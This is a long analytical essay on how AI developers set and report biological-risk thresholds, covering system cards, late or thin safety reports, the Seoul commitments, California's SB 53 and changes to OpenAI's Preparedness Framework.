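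On the long virology tasks, scores between 50% and 80% were supposed to lead to further evaluation, and Sonnet 4 scored in that range both times. Anthropic commented that the model "remains below our rule-in threshold". That was true, but to release Sonnet 4 without stronger safeguards, the company needed to rule the danger out, which required scores below 50%. A reader who saw only the comment would think the model had done worse than it did. This is a small understatement by the definition used here, and I think it is better evidence for the critics than the impossible factor of five, because it bore directly on Sonnet 4's safeguards.

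Anthropic had further evidence, as its own rule required. Deloitte's red-teamers found Sonnet 4 about as capable as the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and clearly weaker than Opus 4. The planning trial's results were consistent with this. A rating based on these two sources is reasonable, but they depend more than the other evidence on small groups and personal judgment.

Anthropic's LAB-Bench threshold was high because it required human-level performance on all four parts of the test. Opus 4 equalled or beat human experts on laboratory procedures, DNA sequences and cloning, but it stayed below the threshold because it did much worse at interpreting scientific figures. As AI Lab Watch points out, Anthropic had written of Sonnet 3.7 that LAB-Bench was saturated and could no longer rule out danger. Anthropic left this out of the next system card and reported only that the new models were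 under the threshold.

### Treating a model as dangerous without saying that it is

Opus 4 was below Anthropic's thresholds on the planning trial, the knowledge questions and LAB-Bench, but Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway. Ho and Berg quote Anthropic as calling the step "precautionary and provisional".

OpenAI did much the same in July 2025, when it gave a High rating to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use a web browser and carry out tasks by itself. It gave GPT-5 the same rating in August but reportedly changed it later. Both times, it said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

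These decisions count against the accusation. A company that had set its thresholds to avoid installing safeguards would have no reason to install them before the evidence required it. Once the safeguards are in place, the exact position of the threshold matters much less for safety.

The less generous view is that a precautionary classification lets a company protect itself without stating what it found. A company could say "we lack definitive evidence" whether it put the chance that the model can help novices at 5% or 90%. It can advertise its caution while implying that the danger is hypothetical. It also has less reason to run the expensive trials that would settle the question. Since it never claimed to have found anything, it can later drop the classification without contradicting itself.

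Anthropic's later practice supports some of this. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company explains that it may say less about whether a model crosses a threshold when the matching safeguards are already in place, because the answer then matters less to its overall risk assessment. This is a sensible use of staff time, but it means the public has less information about what models can do for novices just as the models get better.

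In the same document, Anthropic reversed the burden of proof for the lower level, CB-1, which had by then replaced the earlier ASL-3 threshold. It wrote that it would treat Mythos 5 as CB-1 by default unless it saw compelling evidence to the contrary. By September 2026, Anthropic was writing of the next version, Claude Mythos 5.1, that "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities". That seems to be a finding, sixteen months after the first precaution, though it may be a looser summary of the same default.

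Adding safeguards as a precaution answers the charge about safeguards, at least for the models that received them, but does little to answer it about reporting. Anthropic took this precaution with only one of the two models it released in May 2025, although the other, Sonnet 4, had ambiguous results on several tests. OpenAI released o3 rated below High three months before it took a precautionary approach to ChatGPT agent.

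### Putting a number on the harm

In mid-2025 Greenblatt thought it plausible that three models without the stronger safeguards (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4) had already crossed the thresholds in their companies' own policies. He thought the planning trial came closest to a test that could rule this out, and that Anthropic had handled its biological tests better than its competitors. But Anthropic had published so little about the trial that the public evidence was consistent with the company having picked the thresholds to get the outcome it wanted.

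He wanted companies to state their uncertainty in specific terms, ideally as numbers, and to let independent experts examine the tests and publish their own conclusions. If a company wasn't ready to install safeguards but thought releasing the model was worth the expected deaths, he wanted it to say how many deaths it expected and explain why it was going ahead.

The third demand bears on thresholds because nobody can judge whether a multiple of risk is acceptable without knowing the starting risk. Anthropic's lower line, for example, treats a multiple of 2.8 as acceptable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without AI there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills ten million people, which gives an expected toll of 10,000 deaths a year. If a model multiplied that chance by 2.8, it would add 18,000 expected deaths a year. If the chance had started at 1 in 100,000, the same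 multiple would add only 180.

Real uplift would probably be smaller than uplift on a written plan, and not every attacker would use the model, so the true increase would be lower in both cases. Anthropic says its best estimates of how test results translate into real uplift rely on a probabilistic model, so it has presumably done some calculation of this kind. However, it published the thresholds without the inputs.

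People who replied to Greenblatt raised two objections. One was that no company's lawyers would ever approve such a statement. That is probably true, but it doesn't show that the statement would be a bad idea. The other was that publicly discussing a model's dangerous abilities could encourage people to try them, so companies should report to a trusted third party and let it decide what to publish. This worry is weaker now that companies announce that their models might help novices make biological weapons, and adding an estimate of expected deaths would not give an attacker any more information about how to proceed.

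The demand for outside experts is the easiest to meet. Anthropic keeps some of its thresholds and results secret but says it shares the complete assessment with its outside testing partners. Greenblatt's proposal would require someone with that access and no financial stake to publish a verdict.

### Significant help that stays below the line

By 2026 the hardest judgments were about experts. In June Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted and is available only to a few vetted partners. Anthropic judged that the model did not cross CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors.

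The two statements are compatible because a model reaches CB-2 only if it can replace a world-leading specialist. Helping one, however much, isn't enough. In principle, a model could triple a state laboratory's chance of success and remain below the threshold if the laboratory still needed its best scientist. Anthropic's conclusion comes close to describing such a case, since the company expects that Mythos 5 can speed up expert teams working on novel weapons and materially improve their chances.

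An earlier wording of the threshold would have made the June judgment harder to defend. *CB Threat Models*, which summarizes Anthropic's threat models and its assessment of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, defines CB-2 as the ability to "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, make weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes like COVID-19. Anthropic conceded nearly this about Mythos 5, though only for well-resourced actors and without mentioning damage on that scale. The summary also interprets the old wording as requiring a model to perform like a world-leading expert, so the June version may only spell out how Anthropic had already been applying the threshold.

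#### The evidence on both sides

Anthropic's strongest evidence that the model might have crossed the threshold came from a harmless exercise in plant biology. Six biologists with doctorates each teamed up with an expert in using language models, and each team designed a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists, two of them world-leading, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours.

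Six teams are too few to show that generalists do better. If the two kinds of team were equally good, generalists would still take the top two places by chance one time in five. The specialists' lack of a visible advantage is still worrying, because CB-2 is about whether a model can replace them. The exercise tests that only indirectly, since the specialists had the model too. To measure replacement, Anthropic would need to compare generalists who have the model with specialists who don't.

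For a test of designing RNA sequences and predicting their properties, Anthropic had set one threshold at the 75th percentile of 57 skilled people and another at their best result. Mythos 5 passed the lower threshold on both parts of the test, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human design. These thresholds were demanding but reachable, so they avoid the flaw in the planning trial. However, Anthropic describes the test as a necessary but insufficient indicator, so passing it doesn't count as crossing CB-2.

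However, Anthropic cited two main limitations. Mythos 5 rarely came up with ideas that reviewers thought were new, and it had poor strategic judgment, sometimes carrying out plans after detecting flaws in them. In a separate trial, five teams used the model to work out catastrophic scenarios, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic also couldn't test the model's designs in a laboratory, so the risk could be higher or lower than it estimated.

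Anthropic also leaned towards "not crossed" for two broader reasons. It thinks that AI systems tend to be less useful in real work than their test scores imply, an effect it knows best from software engineering. This is plausible, but Anthropic offers no measurement of it for biology. It also argues that people need a lot of scientific expertise and skill with language models to get the most out of Mythos 5. This argument would be strong for novices but is weak for CB-2, which by definition concerns a well-resourced team that can hire people with the necessary expertise and skill.

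#### Who has to prove what

gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk*, an article on an AI news site, criticizes the structure of the threshold. Its argument is that a single threshold at the dangerous end of the scale biases judgments towards "not crossed", because mixed evidence never seems to be enough. It suggests intermediate warning levels, so that uncertain evidence would push a company towards caution.

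The article is a slight source, but the June system card supports its point. For CB-1, Anthropic assumes that a strong model has crossed the threshold unless compelling evidence shows otherwise. For CB-2, it listed serious evidence on both sides, said that Mythos 5 was near the threshold, and concluded that the model had not crossed it. Under the CB-1 rule, it would have treated Mythos 5 as having crossed the CB-2 threshold. The difference is defensible, since precautions at the higher level are more burdensome and the model's failings in these tests were substantial, but Anthropic doesn't give that defence. Google's alert threshold and "tracked" level already resemble the intermediate levels.

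Despite the rating, Anthropic added new filters to Fable 5 that send advanced biology research requests to a weaker model, and it began a programme to give vetted scientists fuller access. These measures are close to what its policy promises for CB-2. The critics' original argument, that a high threshold saves the company money, doesn't fit this release well.

The remaining risk is theft of the model. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 security and wrote that a sophisticated, well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's abilities without safeguards. It added that it had no indication that such states were prioritizing this, and that the risk was no higher than for other models on the market. That comparison concerns marginal risk, but Anthropic also stated the absolute risk, judging the danger of catastrophe from novel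 weapons to be low, though higher than for any previous model and significantly uncertain. Outsiders can disagree with that judgment, but it is hard to argue that Anthropic concealed it.

#### An outside review

In September, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2, this time "with some uncertainty", and gave the public version, Fable 5.1, the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment posted on the forum LessWrong, agreed that the model probably does not cross the threshold. It is one of the few outside reviews of a particular CB-2 judgment, and it mainly criticizes how Anthropic reached its conclusion.

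The reviewers thought that the decision relied too much on a small number of people. By their count, Anthropic may have used fewer than ten experts for its red-teaming, with only three assessing chemical weapons. They also suspected that Anthropic hadn't brought out the model's full ability in the RNA test, where the model was limited to one million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). They estimated that the human participants' resources cost between two and ten times as much as the model's.

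Anthropic's June results give this suspicion some support. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5 twice the token budget, 24 hours instead of two, and the reports of eight earlier attempts, the model did better on every measure except one. The earlier reports may account for much of the gain, so the comparison doesn't show how much the bigger budget helped.

The reviewers' sharpest criticism was that Anthropic had given outside evaluators a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to test for other dangers, such as those from autonomous behaviour, but disclosed no independent assessment of its chemical and biological risks. In June it had worked with Deloitte, whose staff questioned the model, and Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company that graded the RNA designs. Their work informed Anthropic's judgment but did not check it. The reviewers want a third party to see all the unpublished data, ask follow-up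 questions and publish its own conclusion, and they cite a SecureBio report on one of Anthropic's recent Risk Reports as an example to follow.

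## Late, missing and thin safety reports

The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 had a system card they could dispute. In other cases, companies have published the safety report weeks after releasing the model, published no report, or published one with too little information for anyone to check its conclusion.

A late report delays outside scrutiny until more people are using the model. Someone who spots a flaw in the biology tests on release day can press the company to fix it while few people have used the model. Three weeks later, millions may be using it, and if its weights are open, nobody can recall the copies. A missing report is worse, because outsiders can't tell whether the company tested the model at all. A thin report gives the company's conclusions but not enough detail to check whether the tests support them. It also shields the company from criticism, because critics can only challenge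 what it has published.

A late, missing or thin report does not show that a company hid a bad result, since companies with nothing to hide are also rushed and secretive. As an invented example, if 10% of releases had a worrying biology result, and companies reported late in 60% of those cases and 40% of the rest, a late report would raise the chance of a worrying result only from 10% to about 14%. A late report would be strong evidence if companies were rarely late without bad news, but nobody has enough cases to show that.

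### The record from 2025 to late 2026

| Model | Release | Safety report | What it said on biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | February 2025 | 22 days after release | "On the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Short card on 16 April, longer versions on 28 April and 27 June | No consistent or complete help at key stages |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None | Nothing |
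| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | Below High, but close |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | Danger not ruled out, so ASL-3 as a precaution |
| xAI Grok 4 | July 2025 | None at launch | Nothing at launch |
| Anthropic Mythos 5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | CB-2 not crossed, "a much less clear judgment" |
| Anthropic Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | September 2026 | CB-2 not crossed, "with some uncertainty" |
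| OpenAI GPT-Rosalind-6 | 30 October 2026 | October 2026 | High |

The late and missing reports in this table all date from a few months of 2025. The late reports contained notable findings. OpenAI's card for deep research was the first in which the company wrote that its models were close to helping novices create biological threats, and it came out 22 days after people began using the tool. The delay didn't change which safeguards OpenAI's policy called for, because the rating was still below High. But anyone who wanted to dispute that rating had to wait for the card to see the evidence for it.

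Prompt publication also doesn't guarantee correct figures. The wrong biology score in Astra's system card stood for about eight weeks before OpenAI corrected it.

Reports from companies outside the leading group are still poor. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June, gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment. Meta got a D+, xAI got a D-, and Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed. The grades cover many kinds of testing besides biology, and each reviewer decided how to weigh the evidence, so the grades are only a rough guide to which companies publish useful biology results.

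### What the companies had promised in Seoul

Critics of the 2025 releases mostly cited promises made at the AI Seoul Summit. On 21 May 2024, the first day of the summit, the UK government announced that 16 companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, had agreed to voluntary safety commitments.

The full text appears in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents. Three of its eight numbered paragraphs matter here:

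- Paragraph I commits companies to assess the risks of a frontier model throughout its life, including before they deploy it. They should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate".
- Paragraph VII commits them to public transparency about how they do this. They may hold back information that would increase risk, or that is commercially sensitive, if the harm would be out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share the withheld details with trusted bodies, such as their home governments.
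- Paragraph VIII commits them to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in assessing the risks.

The commitments set no deadline for publishing test results. The words "before deploying" apply to the assessment, so a company that tests a model, releases it and reports three weeks later has arguably kept its word. They also cover only "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones.

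#### Google and the "experimental" release

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said that it beat rivals on standard benchmarks by "meaningful margins". It published nothing about safety tests that day. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, who ran the Gemini product, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental". She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card when it launched the finished product. By that date, according to TIME, the company had rolled the model out to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

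The card that followed on 16 April had only a brief section on safety. *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, notes that the card didn't mention outside testing. An update on 28 April mentioned "third-party external testers" but didn't name them.

On 29 August a cross-party group of 60 British parliamentarians published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, through PauseAI. *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which now lists 63 signatories, accused the company of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments. It asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for its safety reports, and to state for each release which governments and outside bodies tested the model and when.

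Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. It told TIME it had shared the model with outside experts, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and with the UK's AI Security Institute, which it said had received the model only after the public release.

Calling the model "experimental" is a weak excuse, because the Seoul text makes no exception for experimental models and a product open to hundreds of millions of people is deployed in any ordinary sense of the word. But the excuse may not matter much to the charge, since Google says it tested the model before release, as paragraph I calls for. PauseAI says in its own timeline that Google violated only the "spirit" of that paragraph.

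The group has a better case on paragraph VIII. Google did not tell reporters in April whether the British institute had been involved, and its updated card didn't identify anyone. The promise applies even when no outsiders are involved, so Google could have kept it by stating in one sentence that the institute had not yet tested the model. Google wasn't obliged to go to the British institute first, because the commitments define a company's home government by its headquarters, and Google's are in the United States.

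Because Google did not at first name its outside testers, readers could not tell whether anyone outside the company had examined biological risk. This was still unclear after Google named them, since Apollo Research is best known for studying deception by AI systems and Dreadnode for cybersecurity.

A written question in July 2025 asked the British government to assess whether Google had complied with its agreements. A minister avoided taking sides, answering that the government expects all signatories to stand by them (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025).

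#### OpenAI's deep research and GPT-4.1

TIME reports that OpenAI defended the gap before the deep research card by saying it had done "rigorous safety testing". If so, it satisfied paragraph I, and a breach of paragraph VII is again hard to prove because that paragraph sets no deadline. But outsiders could not check the claim until the report came out, and such reports are usually meant to spare them from taking a company's word for it.

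OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, the company argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because o3 and o4-mini beat it on many benchmarks. This fits the Seoul definition fairly well, since GPT-4.1 did not match the most advanced models. If it was weaker than o3 in every relevant way, and o3 was below High on biology, then GPT-4.1 was too.

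The argument has two gaps. OpenAI had never properly justified o3's rating, and a lower score on general benchmarks doesn't show that a model is weaker on biology. OpenAI could have closed the second gap by running its automated biology tests on GPT-4.1 and publishing the scores beside o3's, which would have taken about a page. If a company decides which of its models are frontier models, it can also choose which ones need a report.

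#### xAI and its rivals' researchers

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report. The criticism that followed was unusual because it came from employees of competing laboratories. Samuel Marks, who works on safety at Anthropic, called the launch "reckless", as Fortune (2025) reported. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that publishing a system card was customary and that even DeepSeek did it, according to Futurism.

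Marks and Barak's complaint was correct, although both work for companies that compete with xAI, and Barak's employer, OpenAI, had released GPT-4.1 without a report three months earlier. OpenAI had said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, but xAI could not plausibly have said the same of Grok 4. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but it had not published the results.

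The only firm deadline in the Seoul text was for safety frameworks, which signatories promised to publish by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. xAI had only a draft by then. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong post, records that the company "finally" published a framework and its first model card around the end of that summer. On 29 August, TIME still described Grok 4 as having no safety report. xAI therefore broke the clearest promise in the document, while Google and OpenAI mostly took advantage of vague ones.

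Meta's card for Llama 4, which Nolan describes as about as brief as Google's first, drew similar complaints. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI's British branch, told TIME that his group had singled out Google because it was nearby. He thought the episode showed that voluntary commitments were not working and that Britain needed regulation.

### Scoring what a report leaves out

Complaints that a report is thin can be hard to weigh, because a critic can always ask for one more detail. STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, turns the complaint into a checklist. It covers benchmark tests for chemical and biological risk, and leaves out red-teaming and uplift trials. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

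1. What danger the test is about, and what score would rule the danger in or out.
2. How the test works, including the number of questions and how graders marked the answers.
3. Which version of the model the company tested, and how it drew out the model's abilities.
4. The scores, with their uncertainty and the number of runs.
5. How people did on the same test, or another point of comparison.
6. What the company concluded, what would have changed its mind, and whether anyone disagreed.

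A report earns one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for meeting a stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. For human baselines, for example, the minimum is an appropriate summary of people's scores. Full credit also requires a measure of uncertainty, a reason for the choice of statistic, and a note of any differences between the people's test and the model's.

A company gets credit only for what is in the report itself. An expert score that appears only in the paper that introduced the benchmark doesn't count, because readers shouldn't have to search for it. OpenAI would have lost points for this on o1-preview's ProtocolQA result.

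Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025. Usually, two of the researchers judged each test separately and then settled disagreements as a group. They sent the results to the companies for comment. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so they were judging the reports by their own view of what a good report should contain.

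| Report and test | Criteria met at least in part | Share |
|---|---|---|
| o3, ProtocolQA | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| o3, long written questions | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4, its best-reported test | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 | 26% |

The totals differ because some criteria don't apply to some tests. The counts treat a half-met criterion as met, which makes all three companies look better than they should. They also give every criterion equal weight, although stating the number of questions is trivial compared with stating what would have changed the conclusion. Google's last place probably holds despite these problems, but small differences between the counts mean little.

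Two examples show how much a missing detail can change the impression a report gives. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from published papers and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. A reader of Google's report would have learned that Gemini was improving but not that it was already about as good as specialists. (On the virology test the comparison favours the model, because the experts had taken a harder version.)

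OpenAI's o3 card gave both o1 and o3 59% on the virology test, which suggested no progress in four months. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio ran its recommended version, in which the model has to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Scores on the easier version had probably reached their ceiling. SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 card came out, so OpenAI can't have concealed the difference, but the card still made o3 look no more capable than o1.

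By the definition used here, Google's omission of the expert scores is close to understatement. The scores were public, they made the results look more serious, and Google based its conclusion partly on those results. Nobody outside Google can show that its staff compared the numbers and decided to leave them out.

Every report had something the others lacked. Google gave labelled confidence intervals for the virology test, which OpenAI and Anthropic did not. Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, 16 were partly met by at least one of the three reports, so the companies could have improved considerably just by copying one another. None of the three gave an example question from a biology benchmark, fully described its elicitation, or said concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusion.

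STREAM measures only how well a company reports its tests, so a report could get full marks for carefully describing a useless test, or score zero even though the model is harmless. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using STREAM to judge whether a model is safe.

Nobody appears to have published STREAM scores for a later system card. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a newer reporting scheme, audits public test reporting but doesn't apply STREAM to system cards. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports had become more detailed over time, and the 2026 cards support this on several points. For GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI gave the number of attempts, the share of questions refused and the score it would find concerning. For Mythos 5, Anthropic gave the number of skilled people behind its baseline on the RNA test and the percentile that set its threshold. Google and xAI may not have improved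 as much.

### Withholding details for safety

Companies have a good reason to leave some things out. A detailed account of how testers got past a model's refusals could help someone else do it, and an attacker may learn what to ask from a question about a particular pathogen. The Seoul text and STREAM both allow for such omissions.

The defence is much better for some omissions than for others:

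| Detail | Could publishing it help an attacker? | Did the 2025 reports include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Example question | Yes, unless the company redacts it | No |
| Methods for getting past safeguards | Yes | Not in full |
| Data used to fine-tune for dangerous tasks | Possibly | Not in full |
| Number of questions | No | In some cases |
| Expert baseline | No | Not in Google's |
| Number of attempts and margin of error | No | Inconsistently |
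| Result that would have changed the conclusion | Hardly | Not concretely |

Secrecy is reasonable for the upper rows, but even there a company can do more than stay silent. OpenAI had already published redacted examples of its questions in the January 2024 GPT-4 study, so it knew how to do this. Companies may worry that a published question will end up in a later model's training data and inflate its score, but one question out of a hundred would barely change the result. For anything too dangerous to publish, a statement from an independent body that has seen the details earns the same points.

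Security is no reason to leave out the details in the lower rows, because nobody can make a weapon from knowing that a test had 108 questions or that 19 scientists had a median score of 42%. McCaslin and colleagues asked biosecurity experts and people who knew the companies' testing to flag anything hazardous in their draft criteria, then changed or dropped the criteria that were flagged.

Publishing an expert baseline could advertise the danger, but so do the model scores that companies publish. A government official deciding whether to worry about the danger would learn much more than an attacker from reading that Gemini matched the experts.

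Commercial secrecy explains more, because prompts, tools and computing budgets can show rivals how a company gets the best out of its models. That would justify withholding part of the elicitation section but not the number of runs. The remaining explanation is lack of time, since teams write these reports while the company is preparing a launch. However, McCaslin and colleagues found that they could answer many of the criteria in a few sentences, and they provide a three-page template. Reporting the experts' average score takes little time once a company has recruited them and calculated it.

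Leaving information out of a safety report is a little more suspicious when there is no plausible safety reason for it, but even then the cause is more often haste or habit than concealment. OpenAI, for instance, later published the virology baseline missing from its o1 system card, even though the baseline made its own models look more dangerous.

### What the law now requires

When Google and xAI released the disputed models, the companies were subject only to voluntary promises. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

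These large developers must publish a safety framework on their websites and follow it. Before or at the same time as they release a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of one, they must publish a transparency report. For catastrophic risks, which include expert-level help with biological weapons, the report must summarize:

- the company's assessments of the risk
- the results
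- how far outside evaluators took part
- what else the company did to follow its framework.

They also have to send California's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A company may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, but it must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of information it removed and why.

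Under SB 53, the 22-day gap in 2025 would be a violation if the model was large enough. A company could no longer argue that a model isn't a frontier model because its other products score higher, since the law uses a fixed amount of computing. It might still argue that a release was experimental, because SB 53 doesn't count a release to outsiders if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google would have found it hard to describe a launch to hundreds of millions of users that way.

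SB 53 does much less about thin reports. It requires summaries but doesn't mention expert baselines, confidence intervals or the number of attempts. Google's June 2025 account of Gemini's biology results might well have satisfied it. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A prosecutor could in principle use this against a summary that greatly understated the risk shown in the company's own data, but would need stronger evidence than most outside critics have been able to produce. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with revenue in the tens of billions.

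Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year later. Most large developers have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply, though Meta refused. Under the code, a company gives the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model by the time it goes on the market, or a short interim report if the full one will be slightly late. The full report has to include samples of test questions and the model's answers, which no company published in spring 2025.

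Signatories publish summaries of their safety reports only where this is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove sensitive material. Independent scientists therefore still can't check a thin public report against the fuller private one, as the AI Office can. New York's RAISE Act will add more duties when it takes effect in January 2027.

Release dates also matter less as companies use their strongest models in-house first. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out that companies increasingly use these models to automate their own research, with limited outside oversight. They propose that developers disclose what such models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who is in charge, in system cards or in the private reports that the new laws require.

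The larger weakness in California's SB 53 is that it holds companies to frameworks they write themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored twelve companies' frameworks, found that discretionary wording limits what regulators can verify. A company may also change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The Midas Project has already accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53.

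## Criteria that change between one release and the next

SB 53 holds a company to its own safety framework, but the company can revise that framework in ways that make an unchanged model look safer. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, said it would be "a troubling trend" if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their systems came close to posing them (Goldman and Kahn, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025).

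Critics who object to changed criteria are accusing the developer of moving the goalposts. Anyone can show that a criterion changed by comparing the documents for the two releases, but the critic must also show that the change made a reassuring verdict easier to reach and that the company had no better reason for it.

### Definitions, tests and ratings

A company can reword a threshold's definition of a dangerous ability. It can also change a test's questions, the scoring method or the score it treats as worrying. It can also re-rate a model it has already judged.

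Developers can have honest reasons for changing their criteria. In the first version of its framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI called its thresholds "speculative" and said it would keep refining them. Tests also become less useful as models improve. And a company that classified a model as dangerous only as a precaution should drop that classification if a good trial later shows that the model doesn't help novices.

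A change to the criteria is easiest to trust when the developer has better evidence, gives notice before the change affects a release, and shows old and new results side by side. If it rewords a definition, it should say which existing models would have received a different rating. If it changes a test, it should run older models on the new version. If it changes a rating, it should publish the evidence that led to the change.

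Suppose a company's spring model scores 72% on a troubleshooting test, and the company treats it as dangerous because the threshold is 70%. In the autumn the company switches to a harder test with a 60% threshold and reports that its new model scored 55%. Readers would think the danger had receded, even if the spring model would score only 41% on the harder test. In that case the new model is clearly more capable, and it looks safer only because the threshold is now harder to reach. The company could check this overnight by running the spring model on the new test, which is automated.

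OpenAI has only sometimes shown how changes to its tests affect the results. It didn't report o1's score on the old ProtocolQA when it switched to written answers, but it did rerun o3 after blocking certain websites, so readers could see how much that change mattered.

### OpenAI's biological thresholds in 2023 and 2025

OpenAI's 2023 framework had four levels, Low, Medium, High and Critical, for a category covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The April 2025 version has only High and Critical, and the category covers only biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research, partly because nobody can study nuclear weapons development fully without classified information.

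The biological High threshold changed like this:

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | "Anyone with basic training in a relevant field", such as an introductory biology course | "Anyone with a basic relevant technical background" |
| How much help | "Meaningfully improved assistance" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" |
| Compared with what | Not stated for High, though the lower levels mention existing resources such as textbooks and search engines | Unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 |
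| To make what | A chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat | A known biological or chemical threat |
| Another way to reach High | Enabling an expert to develop a novel threat | None |

The part about novices is almost the same in both versions. If anything, the new one is stricter, because it compares the model with the tools of 2021, while the old one used "existing resources", which by 2025 could have included GPT-4o. A critic who says OpenAI raised the bar for novice uplift would be wrong.

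OpenAI did raise the bar elsewhere. This is how each version would classify a model with one of these abilities and nothing more dangerous:

| What the model can do | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Help experts recreate a known threat | Medium | Below High |
| Help someone with basic training create a known threat | High | High |
| Help an expert develop a novel but weak threat | High | Below High |
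| Enable anyone at all to create a known threat | Critical | High |
| Help an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat | Critical | Critical |
| Make a threat from start to finish without human help | Critical | Critical |

Two abilities in the table moved down a level, and none moved up. The more important of the two is probably help with a weak novel threat. In 2023 OpenAI put this under High because it considered it "a leading indicator for catastrophic new threats", against which defences such as vaccines would be much weaker or missing. The 2025 text gives no reason to think this has stopped being true.

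Under the general principle in OpenAI's change log, High now means that a model significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical means that it creates an unprecedented one. A weak novel threat fits neither definition well, since it is new but not catastrophic. Dropping the expert clause makes the definitions tidier, but it also removes a warning that would have come before the Critical level. The change log entry on the thresholds lists the removal of Low and Medium but not of the expert clause.

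The timing looks bad because OpenAI dated the new framework 15 April 2025 and released o3, which it described as close to the High threshold, the next day. If o3 could have helped an expert develop a weak novel threat, it would have counted as High under the old wording but not under the new. No public evidence shows that it could, and four months earlier specialists testing o1 had found no significant uplift in designing anything both new and feasible. The removed clause has mattered less since July 2025, when OpenAI began treating its most capable models as High because they might help novices.

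#### The missing middle of the scale

OpenAI said it removed Low and Medium because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. A Medium rating indeed required no special safeguards, but it did inform the public. When OpenAI rated GPT-4o Low and then o1-preview Medium, outsiders learned that its models could now help experts plan how to recreate a known biological threat. Under the 2025 framework, a model with that ability and a model without it are both rated only as below High, unless OpenAI adds a comment such as "on the cusp".

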